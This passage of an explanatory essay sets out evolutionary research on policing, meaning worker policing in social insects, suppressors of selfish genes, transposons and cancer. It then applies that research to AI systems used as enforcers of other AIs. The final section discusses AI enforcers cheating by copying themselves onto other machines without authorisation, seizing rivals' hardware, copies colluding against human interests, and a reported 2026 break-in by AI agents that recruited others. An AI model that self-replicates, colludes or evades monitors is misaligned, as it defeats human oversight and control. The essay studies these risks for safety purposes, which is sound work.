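Both results held after correction for ancestry. Lecture slides from the University of Sussex give a p-value of 0.0000000001 for the difference in workers' sons.

The most likely reason for the conflicting results is sample size. Wenseleers and Ratnieks had nearly twice as many species as Hammond and Keller, so they had a better chance of detecting an effect of relatedness, especially if their sample included more independent cases in which kinship favours the queen's sons. They also used direct data on policing for a test that Hammond and Keller had not made.

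The two datasets conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If relatedness alone determined who produced the males, workers would produce nearly all of them wherever it favoured workers' sons, but in the larger sample they produce only 14% on average. So relatedness helps explain why species differ, as Wenseleers and Ratnieks argued. But something else keeps worker reproduction low even where relatedness would favour it, as Hammond and Keller found. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that relatedness leaves much of the variation unexplained.

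In colonies with one queen, kinship favours worker policing only if relatedness among workers is below 0.5. Of the ten species in the table, the honeybee and the German wasp are below that threshold, and the common wasp is almost exactly at it. Yet workers do at least some of the policing in every species except the median wasp, where only the queen polices. The hornet is the clearest exception to the relatedness hypothesis, because its workers' policing is 98% effective although their relatedness is 0.68.

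These ten are probably not typical, since biologists had already chosen to study policing in most of them. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) covers more species and reports that researchers have found worker policing in every species they have studied whose queens mate with several males, and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once. This difference fits the relatedness hypothesis, but it does not establish why workers police, because those in the first group may also be protecting productivity. Hammond and Keller also suspected that the relatedness hypothesis had influenced where biologists looked for policing.

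Species in which workers have no kinship reason to police are therefore more informative. Hammond and Keller cite Hartmann and colleagues' 2003 report of worker policing in a clonal ant. Workers in a clone are genetically identical, so a worker gains no closer kin by removing another's eggs. Efficiency explains policing in this ant much better than kinship does.

### When each motive serves the colony

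The dispute matters because the two motives give police the same interests as their colony under different conditions. Workers who police to make the colony more productive share its interest as long as egg-laying by other workers does harm, however many mates the queen has. They have no reason to act against laying that does little damage.

Workers that police to favour closer kin are aligned first with the queen, and the colony benefits only if removing other workers' eggs also makes it more productive. If queens began to mate only once, workers would lose this kinship motive for policing over evolutionary time, however much damage workers' egg-laying did.

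Biologists discovered worker policing in honeybees, but honeybees are a poor species for finding out which of the two motives matters more, because both could explain the policing. Queens mate with many males, and a colony would lose much of its labour if a third of its workers laid eggs.

### Where the worker caste came from

Policing may keep honeybee workers from laying eggs today without having caused the worker caste to evolve. Biologists call a society eusocial if some members specialise in helping others reproduce. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, argues that permanently sterile castes arose only in families where the mother had one mate for life.

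The argument compares raising siblings with raising offspring. On Boomsma's scale, which gives half of Frank's value for a brother, a female is related to her offspring by 0.5. If her mother mated once, she is related to her sisters by 0.75 and to her brothers by 0.25, which also averages 0.5. Under lifetime monogamy, she therefore does better by staying to help if this consistently adds even slightly more than one sibling for each offspring she gives up. If her mother mated with two males, her average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.375, and she needs to add 1.33 siblings for each offspring. With ten males, she needs to add about 1.8.

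Data on living species support this order of events. *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues, 2008) compiled the number of mates per female in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants, and used a family tree of these species to estimate the most likely mating behaviour of each group's ancestor. In all eight independent origins of eusociality examined, the ancestral females mated with one male. Multiple mating always evolved later, and queens with more than two effective mates occur only in groups whose workers can no longer mate. Workers in those groups had already lost the ability to become queens by the time relatedness fell sharply.

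The biologist E. O. Wilson objected in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that Hughes and colleagues had left out many lineages that never became eusocial, and that multiple mating could have evolved later for reasons unrelated to kinship. His first objection has some force, because finding monogamy at every origin of eusociality is less striking if most solitary bees and wasps also mate once. The finding still counts against the idea that low relatedness was common when eusociality began. *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality* (Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues, 2011) defended the monogamy account again.

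Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little evidence for Richard Alexander's 1974 suggestion that parents might instead have forced their daughters to help. Many of the coercive behaviours biologists observe today make sense only in a society that already has workers. Mothers might have underfed some daughters so that they could do little but help, but in the paper wasp *Polistes annularis*, females that start nests vary in size about as much as all the females from the nests where they grew up. Ratnieks and Wenseleers add that both parents and siblings gain from forcing a daughter to help, so if coercion were enough, eusociality should have evolved more often.

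Their model also shows how far relatedness could have gone without police. In a large unpoliced colony with a queen, the share of workers that should lay is

(1 − R)/(1 + R),

where R is again the relatedness between sisters. This gives 14% if the queen mated once, 33% if she mated twice and 54% if she mated with ten males. A monogamous family could therefore have kept most of its workers at work without any policing, but it could not have reached the honeybee's level of restraint.

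Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, treat this further loss of egg-laying as a separate question from the origin of workers that stay at home and never mate. They were responding to a model by Olejarz and colleagues in which a gene for worker sterility could sometimes spread when queens mated twice but not when they mated once. That model allowed only genes that made every worker expressing them completely sterile. If such a gene is rare and recessive, half the workers in an affected colony are sterile when the queen has mated once, but only a quarter when she has mated twice. Double mating could therefore appear to favor sterility simply because a colony works best with a quarter of its workers sterile.

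Davies and Gardner also allowed genes that sterilise only some of their carriers, so that colonies with singly or doubly mated queens could reach that level. They simulated 500,000 cases where a sterile worker's sacrifice did not harm other laying workers. Sterility could spread only under single mating in about 36,000 of these cases, and only under double mating in none. Single mating thus favours workers who give up laying voluntarily, but it works against policing that favours closer kin.

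This suggests a sequence in which relatedness first produced helpers, queens later began to mate with more males, and policing then prevented the increase in laying that lower relatedness would have caused. Hornets and their relatives may not have followed this sequence. Hammond and Keller point out that the European hornet, which branched off early from the other wasps in its group, has worker policing although its queens mate once. They think the common ancestor of these wasps probably already had worker policing, which later weakened or disappeared in the tree wasp and its closest relatives. If that ancestor's queens also mated once, its workers must have begun policing for some reason other than closer kinship with the queen's sons.

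## Selfish genes, cancers and parasitic worker bees

The insect comparisons cover societies that hold together, whether their policing is strict or lax. To learn how policing fails, biologists have to study cheats that spread despite it. Some of the best-understood cheats are genes, because researchers can often identify the cheating gene, its victim and the genes that suppress it, and can separate or combine them by crossing animals.

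### A gene that kills rival sperm

In fair meiosis, the two chromosomes of a pair have the same chance of getting into a sperm or egg. Frank explains that a gene then cannot gain at the expense of the copy it is paired with, so it can leave more descendants only if the whole organism does. Fair meiosis is therefore one way of repressing competition.

A meiotic driver is a gene that gets into more than half of its carrier's sperm or eggs. One of the most famous is *Segregation Distorter* (SD), a set of linked genes on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. *Distinct spermiogenic phenotypes underlie sperm elimination* dates the first description of SD to 1959 and counts 19 independent drivers that act in male *Drosophila*.

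Gingell and McLean (2020), in *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, and Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, describe what happens in a male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary one:

1. The SD chromosome carries an extra, shortened copy of *RanGAP*, a gene whose protein helps to control traffic into and out of the cell nucleus. The shortened protein still works, but it ends up inside the nucleus, where it doesn't belong.
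2. There it traps another protein, Ran, which disrupts the import of further proteins.
3. A developing sperm has to pack its DNA tightly by importing proteins called protamines, which replace the proteins that held the DNA before. With import disrupted, this replacement fails.
4. The sperm that fail to mature are those whose second chromosome carries a long stretch of repeated DNA called *Responder*. The SD chromosome has too few repeats to be vulnerable, so its own sperm survive.

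A chromosome with fewer than 100 *Responder* repeats is immune, while one with more than about 2,000 is extremely sensitive. Nobody yet knows why the repeats make a sperm vulnerable. Edvalson and colleagues found that small RNA molecules made from *Responder* were about half as abundant as normal in the testes of flies with one version of SD. When they deleted the extra *RanGAP* copy, the RNA returned to roughly normal levels and only 54% of offspring inherited the SD chromosome. The RNA was not depleted in flies with a second version of SD, so the same driver may work differently on different chromosomes.

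The extra gene (the driver) has to stay with the immune stretch of *Responder*. If the two chromosomes of a pair exchanged pieces, the driver could end up beside a long stretch of *Responder* and destroy the sperm that carried it. Most SD chromosomes have inversions (segments that run backwards), which prevent such exchanges. The inversions also hold in place at least three other genes that strengthen the driver. These genes benefit from the cheating because they usually end up in the same sperm as the driver.

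### The suppressors of Segregation Distorter

SD occurs in most fruit-fly populations worldwide, but on fewer than 10% of second chromosomes in each. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) asked why it is so rare. Flies might have lost the *Responder* repeats that make them vulnerable, or genes elsewhere in the genome might stop SD from working.

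Chang and colleagues crossed 90 inbred strains from North Carolina with flies carrying a strong version of SD. Without suppressors, a male passes this version to all of his offspring. Only two strains appeared to have too few repeats to be vulnerable. Of the other 88, 74 carried something that reduced SD's share of the offspring to below 90%. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 52 of 90 strains. The 90% threshold is generous, since a strain in which 89% of offspring inherited SD would count as having a suppressor, but many strains reduced SD's share much further.

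The suppressors were on several chromosomes. Chang and colleagues traced one strong suppressor to an 88-gene section of the X chromosome. SD males with this suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for those without it. SD destroys about half of a male's sperm, so a gene that blocks it can roughly double his fertility and be passed on to more offspring, even though it is on a different chromosome from SD.

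These suppressors may not all have evolved in response to SD. They are also common in a Texas population that has no SD, and mutations in many genes can weaken SD. Some flies may therefore have been protected by chance before they encountered it. SD chromosomes also tend to accumulate harmful mutations, because inversions limit the exchanges that would remove them, so suppression is probably only part of why SD is rare.

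### Why most genes gain by suppressing a cheat

Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, considered drivers that spread through a population even though they raise its death rate. A gene on another chromosome has the same chance of transmission whether or not the driver cheats, so it shares the harm but not the benefit. Nearly every gene in the genome is in this position, so a large majority of Leigh's "parliament of genes" benefits from suppressing the driver.

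The argument leaves open whether suppression itself reduces fitness, how long suppressors take to appear, and whether drivers evolve in ways that make them harder to stop. Scott and West (2019) tested the argument in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, using models of "trait distorters", genes that spread by changing some trait of the organism. One example is a gene on the X chromosome that causes a male to have mostly daughters, who inherit his X.

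In their basic model, a distorter gets into a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its carrier's offspring instead of half, and reduces the number of offspring by a fraction c. It spreads if

t(1 − c) > c.

The left side is what the distorter gains through biased transmission, and the right side is what it loses because its carrier has fewer offspring. A suppressor that reduces the number of offspring by a fraction s then spreads if s is less than c. In one of Scott and West's examples, a distorter of strength k has t = k and c = k/2, and s is 0.1. This gives the following results:

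| Strength of distorter (k) | Offspring that inherit it | Offspring lost by its carrier | Does a suppressor spread? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 55% | 5% | No |
| 0.2 | 60% | 10% | Neither gain nor loss |
| 0.6 | 80% | 30% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 95% | 45% | Yes |

The distorters that escape suppression are therefore the ones that do little harm. Scott and West think s is usually very small in nature, because many suppressors work by destroying the distorter's RNA, which takes few resources. If they are right, only very weak distorters escape.

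A distorter might last longer if it stayed just below the threshold, but while there is no suppressor, a stronger version gets into more offspring than a weaker one and replaces it. In this example, distorters keep getting stronger well past k = 0.2, and a suppressor can then spread and remove them. Scott and West conclude that distorters tend to cause their own elimination.

They also allowed for delays, since a distorter can do damage before a suppressor appears. Let θ be the fraction of the genome that gains from the distortion (the cabal). If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion over evolutionary time is about

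k × θ/(1 − θ).

Genes on the X chromosome and outside the nucleus, which could gain from an excess of daughters, make up about 4% of a woman's genes. With k = 0.6, the average distortion is then 0.6 × 0.04/0.96, or 0.025. If these genes made up half the genome, it would be 0.6, the same as with no suppression. Genome size doesn't affect the average, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion. But if suppressors arose a tenth as often per gene as distorters, the average in the first case would rise from 0.025 to 0.25.

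Evidence from flies broadly supports the model. Populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger sex-ratio distorters tend to have stronger suppression. In two *Drosophila* species, suppressors evolved during experiments with a distorter on the X chromosome. Crosses between species sometimes produce offspring with a skewed sex ratio, because a distorter from one parent is separated from the genes that normally suppress it.

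### Where the majority is less reliable

Scott and West deliberately left out drivers such as SD, which gain by destroying rival sperm rather than by changing a trait. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, studied these drivers and asked whether their suppressors usually come from the uninvolved majority of genes. Suppressors could also come from the genes beside the driver's victim. These genes suffer when the organism does worse, as other genes do, and the driver also keeps them out of sperm or eggs.

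Veller's model measures drive by δ, where the driver gets into a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of the sperm or eggs of an individual with one copy. A new suppressor on another chromosome is about 2δ times as likely to become established as one right beside the driver's location. With weak drive, the suppressor beside it therefore has the better chance. However, there are many more genes on other chromosomes, and they can make up for this by their numbers. If the genome consists of n equal chromosomes that never exchange pieces, suppression is more likely to come from another chromosome when

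n > 1 + 1/(2δ).

A driver that ends up in every sperm but acts only in males has an average δ of 0.5 across the two sexes, so three chromosomes are enough. If δ is 0.05, the genome needs at least 12. Suppression of strong drivers is therefore more likely to come from Leigh's majority, while suppression of weak ones more often comes from genes that protect their own transmission, which Veller calls the "party" rather than the parliament.

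Some drivers have lasted a very long time. The *t*-haplotype in house mice has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years, and its transmission can reach 99%, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*. It is a large block of linked genes that disables the tails of sperm that lack it, while an antidote protects sperm that carry it. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, males with one copy passed it to 89.7% of 175 offspring when they mated with females that had none. About 10% of wild mice carry it, according to *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely*.

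Most versions of the *t*-haplotype kill mice that inherit the same version from both parents, which helps explain why it hasn't taken over. It is harder to explain why suppressors haven't eliminated it. *Ancient gene drives* calls the survival of such drivers an evolutionary paradox, since biologists usually expect a driver either to spread to the whole population or to disappear once suppressed. By Leigh's reasoning, most mouse genes would gain if the *t*-haplotype stopped working, so this case shows that a majority interest in suppression doesn't guarantee that effective suppressors will evolve.

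### Removing the opportunity to compete

Suppressors usually spread after a cheat has appeared. An organism can also limit cheating in advance by leaving its parts few opportunities to compete.

Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from bacteria and still have some genes of their own. If both parents passed on their mitochondria, two unrelated lineages would meet in the same offspring. The one that multiplied faster could reach more of the next generation, even if it harmed the cell. In most species, only one parent passes on its mitochondria, which keeps unrelated lineages apart.

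Ågren and colleagues modelled early cells whose sperm and eggs were the same size and both contributed mitochondria. In the model, selfish mitochondria evolved easily, and inheritance from only one parent then evolved as a way to control them. A single-celled alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, offers a hint that this happened in nature. One mating type passes on the mitochondria, and the other passes on the chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis. The cell also eliminates the other parent's mitochondria and chloroplasts in different ways and at different times. This suggests that the two patterns of inheritance evolved separately, each in response to its own conflict, although other advantages of inheritance from one parent may have contributed.

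However, inheritance from one parent creates a new conflict. Mitochondria that pass only through mothers gain nothing from sons or pollen, and in plants, several mitochondrial genes make the male parts of flowers sterile. Genes in the nucleus have evolved to restore male fertility. In the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, researchers rarely see male sterility until they cross it with a related species, because hybrids can inherit the sterilising genes without the matching restorer genes.

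*Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside insect cells and pass to offspring through eggs, cause a similar problem. In the Great Eggfly butterfly, they killed so many male eggs that only a few percent of adults were male. Then a gene that protects males spread within a few generations.

Transposable elements, or transposons, are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. Cells silence many of them with small RNA molecules that match the transposon's sequence. Silencing can evolve quickly. Researchers noticed the P element in *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s because it caused sterility and other defects in some crosses, and American populations evolved the ability to silence it in less than 40 years. In the plant *Arabis alpina*, silencing seems to have weakened, and DNA derived from transposons now takes up more space than the entire genome of some related species.

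Davies, Ågren and Foster (2026), in *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution*, asked what would happen without silencing. They found that this depends on whether transposons share the proteins that copy them. Some transposons share these proteins, so one that makes more of the protein mostly helps to copy others. If a genome contains an average of n̄ transposons of the same family, only 1/n̄ of the extra copies are its own. Other transposons mostly copy themselves, so they get the benefit of any extra protein they make.

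An extra copy also harms the host, and the transposon that made it shares in that harm for as long as the two remain in the same genome. This lasts two generations on average, because sexual reproduction separates them half the time. Using u for the rate of copying per generation, Davies and colleagues found that selection favours faster copying when

- u < 1/(2n̄), if transposons share their copying proteins
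- u < 1/2, if each transposon copies only itself.

In a genome with 500 transposons that copy one another, a transposon stops benefiting from faster copying once the rate reaches 0.001, the top of the usual natural range of 0.00001 to 0.001. For transposons that copy only themselves, the limit is 500 times higher. In simulations, these transposons kept evolving to copy themselves faster until the host population died out. Neither parasitic elements that exploited the transposons nor selection against the damage the transposons caused prevented this. Only active suppression by the host prevented it, and to stop the conflict from escalating, the suppression had to act after the cell had copied the transposon's DNA into RNA.

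Leo Buss's example, the early separation of an animal's reproductive cells from the rest, also removes an opportunity to compete. A later mutation that makes a skin or liver cell multiply faster can't reach the next generation. This removes the long-term reward for cheating, but the cell can still multiply while the animal is alive.

### Cancer and the limits of a single lifetime

Cancer develops when a body fails to suppress such cells. Cells mutate as they divide, and a mutation that makes a cell divide faster than its neighbours, or survive when it should die, leaves more copies of itself in the body. Selection among the cells continues until the animal dies, and the cancer almost always dies with it.

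Bodies therefore have a large advantage over their cancers. A mutation that improves an animal's defences can pass to its offspring, so defences can build up over millions of years. A tumour that evolves a way around them normally dies with the animal, and the next tumour has to start again from a healthy cell.

The self-destruction of damaged cells is one of these defences. It can evolve because the other cells in the body carry nearly identical genes and benefit when a dangerous cell dies. Ågren and colleagues also describe several others. Many mutations that promote tumours in blood stem cells also make the cell more likely to turn into a type that no longer divides. Tissues can physically push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system destroys others. A cancer has to get past all of these defences, and most potential cancers presumably don't.

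Elephants may be an example of stronger suppression. They have far more cells than humans in which a cancer could start, yet a smaller share of elephants die of cancer. Humans have a single copy of *TP53*, a gene that helps trigger self-destruction in damaged cells, while elephants have several, and elephant cells destroy themselves much more often when their DNA is damaged. Extra copies might also make it harder for one mutation to disable the system. Ågren and colleagues are right to say only that the extra copies may explain the difference, because elephants and humans differ in many other ways.

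The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils is an exception because its cells can pass from one animal to another. An adaptation that helps the tumour avoid one devil's immune system can therefore carry over to the next. The cancer has come to threaten the whole species. The devils seem to be evolving resistance, though, so the contest is now between two lineages that can both adapt over many generations.

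### Honeybee workers whose eggs survive

In rare "anarchistic" lineages of honeybee, workers lay eggs while the queen is present, and the eggs escape the usual policing.

These workers appear to escape policing by imitating the queen. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, their heads produce more 9-HDA, one of the queen's chemical signals. Their eggs also carry high levels of compounds resembling those from a gland that queens use in laying. The imitation presumably protects both the workers and their eggs, but the evidence is mostly the chemical resemblance itself.

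Anarchistic workers also have to start laying eggs despite the queen's signals, which keep most workers' ovaries inactive. *Sensory Response System of Social Behavior Tied to Female Reproductive Traits* reports that anarchistic workers have smaller ovaries on average than ordinary workers but are more likely to lay when a queen is present. This suggests they are less sensitive to her signals rather than generally more fertile. Researchers have bred an anarchistic strain by selection, so the tendency must be at least partly genetic.

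Anarchistic bees may be rare partly because they need both changes. A worker who lays ordinary eggs will lose nearly all of them, and a worker who could produce queen-like eggs gains nothing unless she lays. A colony with many laying workers would probably also lose some of their labour, as happens in other social insects.

Cape honeybees (*Apis mellifera capensis*), from the far south of South Africa, can do much more damage. In a Cape worker's unfertilised egg, two nuclei produced during meiosis fuse, giving the egg two sets of chromosomes, so it can develop into a female instead of a male. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that this happens in more than 99% of the eggs laid by Cape workers, compared with fewer than 1% in other honeybees.

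A Cape worker can therefore have daughters without mating, and those daughters can have daughters in turn. Cape workers enter colonies of other honeybees, lay eggs there and use the colony's food and labour to raise their young. Like the devils' cancer, a lineage of these workers can outlive its host by moving to another, in this case a new colony.

Host workers would gain by removing a Cape worker's eggs, since they are not her close relatives and her offspring take resources from their colony, but they fail to recognise the parasite. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes Cape workers that produce queen-like chemicals in several glands. Host workers treat them as "false queens", and the Cape workers come to dominate reproduction in colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Ågren and colleagues note that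 worker lineages that lay eggs and escape policing can make colonies collapse and devastate apiaries.

*Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* links the Cape bee's parasitism to several places in the genome, so its genetics is probably not simple. Besides being able to produce daughters, parasitic workers have to enter a colony, activate their ovaries and pass as queens.

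Common wasps may be better protected against this kind of imitation. Their juvenile hormone controls both a female's fertility and the chemicals that mark a queen's eggs. A worker who marked her eggs like a queen's would therefore tend to produce similar signals on her own body, which other workers could use to detect that she was fertile. Selection might eventually separate the two signals, but a worker would need more changes to cheat unnoticed.

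### What surviving cases cannot show

The survey by Ågren and colleagues, the source of many of these cases, also describes the bobtail squid, which houses light-producing bacteria in a special organ. Each new generation of squid picks up its bacteria from the sea instead of inheriting them. The squid keeps out other species and harms bacteria that fail to produce light, and almost no selfish behaviour remains. Policing by a host can apparently be enough to suppress selfish behaviour even when its partners' descendants will live with other hosts.

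Ågren and colleagues also built models based on examples ranging from early replicating molecules to plants and their pollinators. Enforcement evolved in all of the models under a wide range of conditions, though less readily when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness. This shows that enforcement could evolve in many kinds of group, but it doesn't show how often enforcement has evolved in nature.

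Comparisons of related species provide stronger evidence than a list of separate examples, because they can show whether cooperation is more common where enforcement is stronger. Besides the bees and wasps, the survey describes fig trees that drop fruits containing the larvae of wasps that failed to pollinate them. In the fig species that do this most readily, more of the wasps carry pollen.

Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only systems in which biologists have looked for enforcement. They suspect that biologists overlook the most effective enforcement because cheats rarely appear where it works well. For example, suppressed drivers may be detectable only in hybrids. If they are right, enforcement is even more common than the survey suggests.

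A different bias makes enforcement look more reliable than it is. Groups that failed to suppress their cheats may have died out, and a survey of living species would miss them. If Davies and colleagues are right about transposons that copy only themselves, every surviving host must have some way to suppress them. That would be true whether 99 of every 100 host lineages evolved suppression in time or only one did, so studying the survivors can show that suppression was necessary but not how likely it was to evolve.

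Biologists can avoid some of this problem by observing invasions as they happen. The P element recently moved from *Drosophila melanogaster* into *Drosophila simulans*, where it causes deformities and sterility, and several strains already seem able to silence it. The Great Eggfly recovered from its male-killing bacteria just as quickly. Both examples suggest that suppression can evolve fast when a cheat does serious harm. But biologists may be more likely to notice invasions of common species, whose large populations give a suppressor more chances to arise. To estimate how often suppression evolves in time, they would need to follow many invasions from the beginning, including those that drive the host extinct.

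## How far the biology applies to AI enforcers

Biologists have observed policing succeed and fail in living populations, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that police one another. Any lesson for AI enforcers therefore rests on an analogy, which holds only to the extent that the conditions that keep biological police effective and aligned also hold for AI.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) comes close to proposing AI enforcers on evolutionary grounds. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power. As one defence, he suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of cooperating AIs that would stop any single AI from gaining too much power. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of human groups, in which weaker members join forces against anyone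 who tries to dominate them.

Hendrycks thinks a Leviathan, a coalition of AIs, may be the best protection against an AI that has already turned malicious. But he warns that it couldn't restrain one AI stronger than all the others together, and that it might turn against humans, in which case helping AIs to cooperate would have been catastrophic. He therefore wants the coalition to depend on people, but he doubts that dependence would be easy to maintain, because people have little to offer advanced AIs.

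*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) warns that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. How well the biology of policing applies to AI depends partly on which scenario describes the AI population.

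### Humans do not belong to the reproducing group

When animals or genes police their own group, they or their relatives benefit. Honeybee workers, for example, gain brothers. Humans are not part of the AI population in this sense, so AI systems can become more numerous while people become worse off.

In Frank's policing model, policing starts to spread when r(1 − r) > cr, where the left side is the part of the group's improved success that returns to the police and their relatives. If the whole improvement goes to humans instead, the left side is zero, so policing that reduces the enforcer's own success cannot spread.

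Competition between groups doesn't solve the problem either. In human societies, punishing cheats can spread even though punishers lose by it, because groups that punish cooperate better and outcompete other groups. Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that AI systems that share with humans lack this advantage. They can't use what they give to humans to expand, so even a population in which every system shares faithfully is at a disadvantage.

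For example, two separate AI populations might start at the same size. One reinvests everything it produces and doubles each period. The other gives a tenth of its output to humans, so it grows by 90%. After 20 periods, the second population makes up only about 26% of the total, although none of its members cheats and it spends nothing on enforcement.

The most serious difference between AI enforcers and biological police is that AI enforcers may get nothing in return for policing, whereas the explanations for policing in nature all depend on some return to the police. If AI enforcers get no return, humans would be in the position of beekeepers, who can rely on policing among their bees only while it also benefits the bees.

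Helping humans might benefit AI systems indirectly if prosperous people build more computers for them to run on. But Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, note that AI systems that did nothing could share this benefit. This is the second-order free-rider problem again. To give AI enforcers a reason to protect humans, humans would have to direct the rewards to the enforcers that did so.

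### Why a host is a better comparison than a hive

Frank's model of a host and its symbionts avoids part of this problem, because the host can benefit from order among symbionts that are not its kin. For instance, a bacterium inside the bobtail squid does well only if it produces light for the squid. Humans could similarly tie an enforcer's computing power and number of copies to how well it serves them.

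But the squid does its own policing. Humans who rely on AI enforcers would be more like a squid that relied on some of its bacteria to remove the others. Rewarding those bacteria for good policing would help only if the squid could tell whether they had policed well.

Many symbionts also need their hosts. Hendrycks gives the example of corals, which shelter algae and supply compounds the algae need for photosynthesis. The algae give the corals as much as 90% of the organic material they make. He suggests that designers could create a similar dependence by building AI systems that function properly only if humans are doing well. However, he expects selection to favor AI systems that don't need humans, because they would be more efficient. He regards the dependence mainly as a way to gain time.

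Humans have one advantage over Frank's hosts, which may wait many generations to benefit from removing their symbionts' opportunities to compete. People can adopt such a safeguard because they foresee its value, and if they control the systems involved, they can apply it to all of them at once.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) considers whether humans and AI could eventually stop being separate. Some major evolutionary transitions joined relatives, as when cells formed animals, while others joined unlike partners, as when a microbe living inside another gave rise to mitochondria. Rainey thinks a human version of the beehive is extremely unlikely, because individuals would gain too much by breaking the rules that held each group together. He considers a union of humans and AI much more feasible.

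It would require a rule that whenever people have a child, someone copies the contents of the parents' AI devices to a device for the child. Each family's AI would then pass to the next generation along with the family's genes. If some combinations of person and AI left more descendants than others, selection would act on the combination, and Rainey expects the partners to become more dependent on each other.

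Rainey uses an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, one red and one green, to show that an outside rule can hold partners together. Researchers started 60 communities with equal mixtures of both strains. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains survived. The researchers had no stake in either strain's reproduction, but they overcame the green strain's advantage by controlling which communities reproduced.

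Commercial AI doesn't fit Rainey's scenario well. A company can copy one model to millions of customers, so the model's success doesn't depend on how many children any particular customer has. Selection among families would also take human generations, while developers can replace a model much faster. Even if the scenario came about, it would align each AI with the family that passed it on, which might not make it safe for anyone else. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups could manipulate what parents pass on. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* reports later work by Rainey and Michael Hochberg on the same idea, which it describes as still speculative.

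### What an AI enforcer could gain by cheating

Biological police are more likely to stay honest when they gain little by cheating. A honeybee worker who lays an egg will almost certainly lose it, and honest punishers in the corruption game are stable only if corrupt punishers lose more than they gain. The worker gains a son if her egg survives, but it is less clear what an AI enforcer would gain by cheating.

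The most literal equivalent for an AI enforcer is a copy of itself. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. An enforcer might have unusually good opportunities to do this, since it would need access to the systems it polices.

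An enforcer could also gain by shutting down another system and taking over its hardware or customers. It would then resemble a tree wasp worker who eats a rival's egg to make room for her own, and it would gain from removing harmless systems as well as harmful ones. Operators could reduce this incentive by giving the freed resources to someone other than the enforcer.

Influence over later systems is harder to control. Hendrycks argues that an AI can pass on its traits without being copied, by designing later AIs, creating their training data or serving as an example for them to imitate. An enforcer that helped to train, test or choose its successor could therefore pass on its faults. Chassang suggests that something comparable happened in 2026, when AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Accounts of the attack suggest that deviant agents persuaded others to join them rather than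 making more copies of themselves.

A newly trained enforcer may have no interest in any of these things. Bees lay eggs because natural selection has favoured reproduction, whereas an AI's aims depend on how its developers trained it. But Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe what an AI does rather than what it intends. If an enforcer's habits lead people to use it more widely, those habits will become more common whether or not it was trying to spread them.

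If operators kept whichever enforcers shut down the most systems, they would favour enforcers that shut down too many, even if no enforcer wanted anything for itself. To judge whether an enforcer gains by cheating, an operator therefore has to consider what makes it more widely used as well as its goals.

### Policing among identical copies

An operator can run thousands of copies of the same model. In biological terms, the copies are a clone with a relatedness (r) of 1, so the benefit of policing in Frank's model, r(1 − r), is zero. As long as the copies stay identical and have the same aims, none has a reason to remove another to make room for itself.

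If copies of an AI share aims that conflict with human interests, none of them has a reason to stop the others from pursuing those aims. Clonal ants that police one another apparently do so to keep their colony productive. Copies of an AI might similarly restrain one that wasted their shared resources but tolerate one that deceived people.

Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another over humans, who are more closely related to cows than to AIs. He states the mathematical condition for kin selection backwards, since helping relatives can spread when the ratio of cost to benefit is below relatedness, not above it. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion about humans and AIs, because their relatedness is effectively zero.

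His prediction that AIs will favour one another is less secure, because being identical doesn't automatically make copies loyal. Kin selection produces loyalty by making some variants more common than others, and a population of identical copies has no variants. The more immediate danger is a defect that the copies inherit from the original model.

Adding more copies does little to protect against such a defect. Suppose an enforcer overlooks 10% of harmful actions. Three enforcers that make mistakes independently will all overlook the same action only 0.1% of the time, but three copies with the same blind spot will still overlook 10%. Low genetic diversity leaves Tasmanian devils similarly exposed to their contagious cancer. Lo and Zhao add that copies sharing the same infrastructure can also break down at the same time.

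Leigh's parliament of genes also depends on variety, because it works only if most of the genes gain nothing from the cheating. If every enforcer is a copy of one model, there is no such majority.

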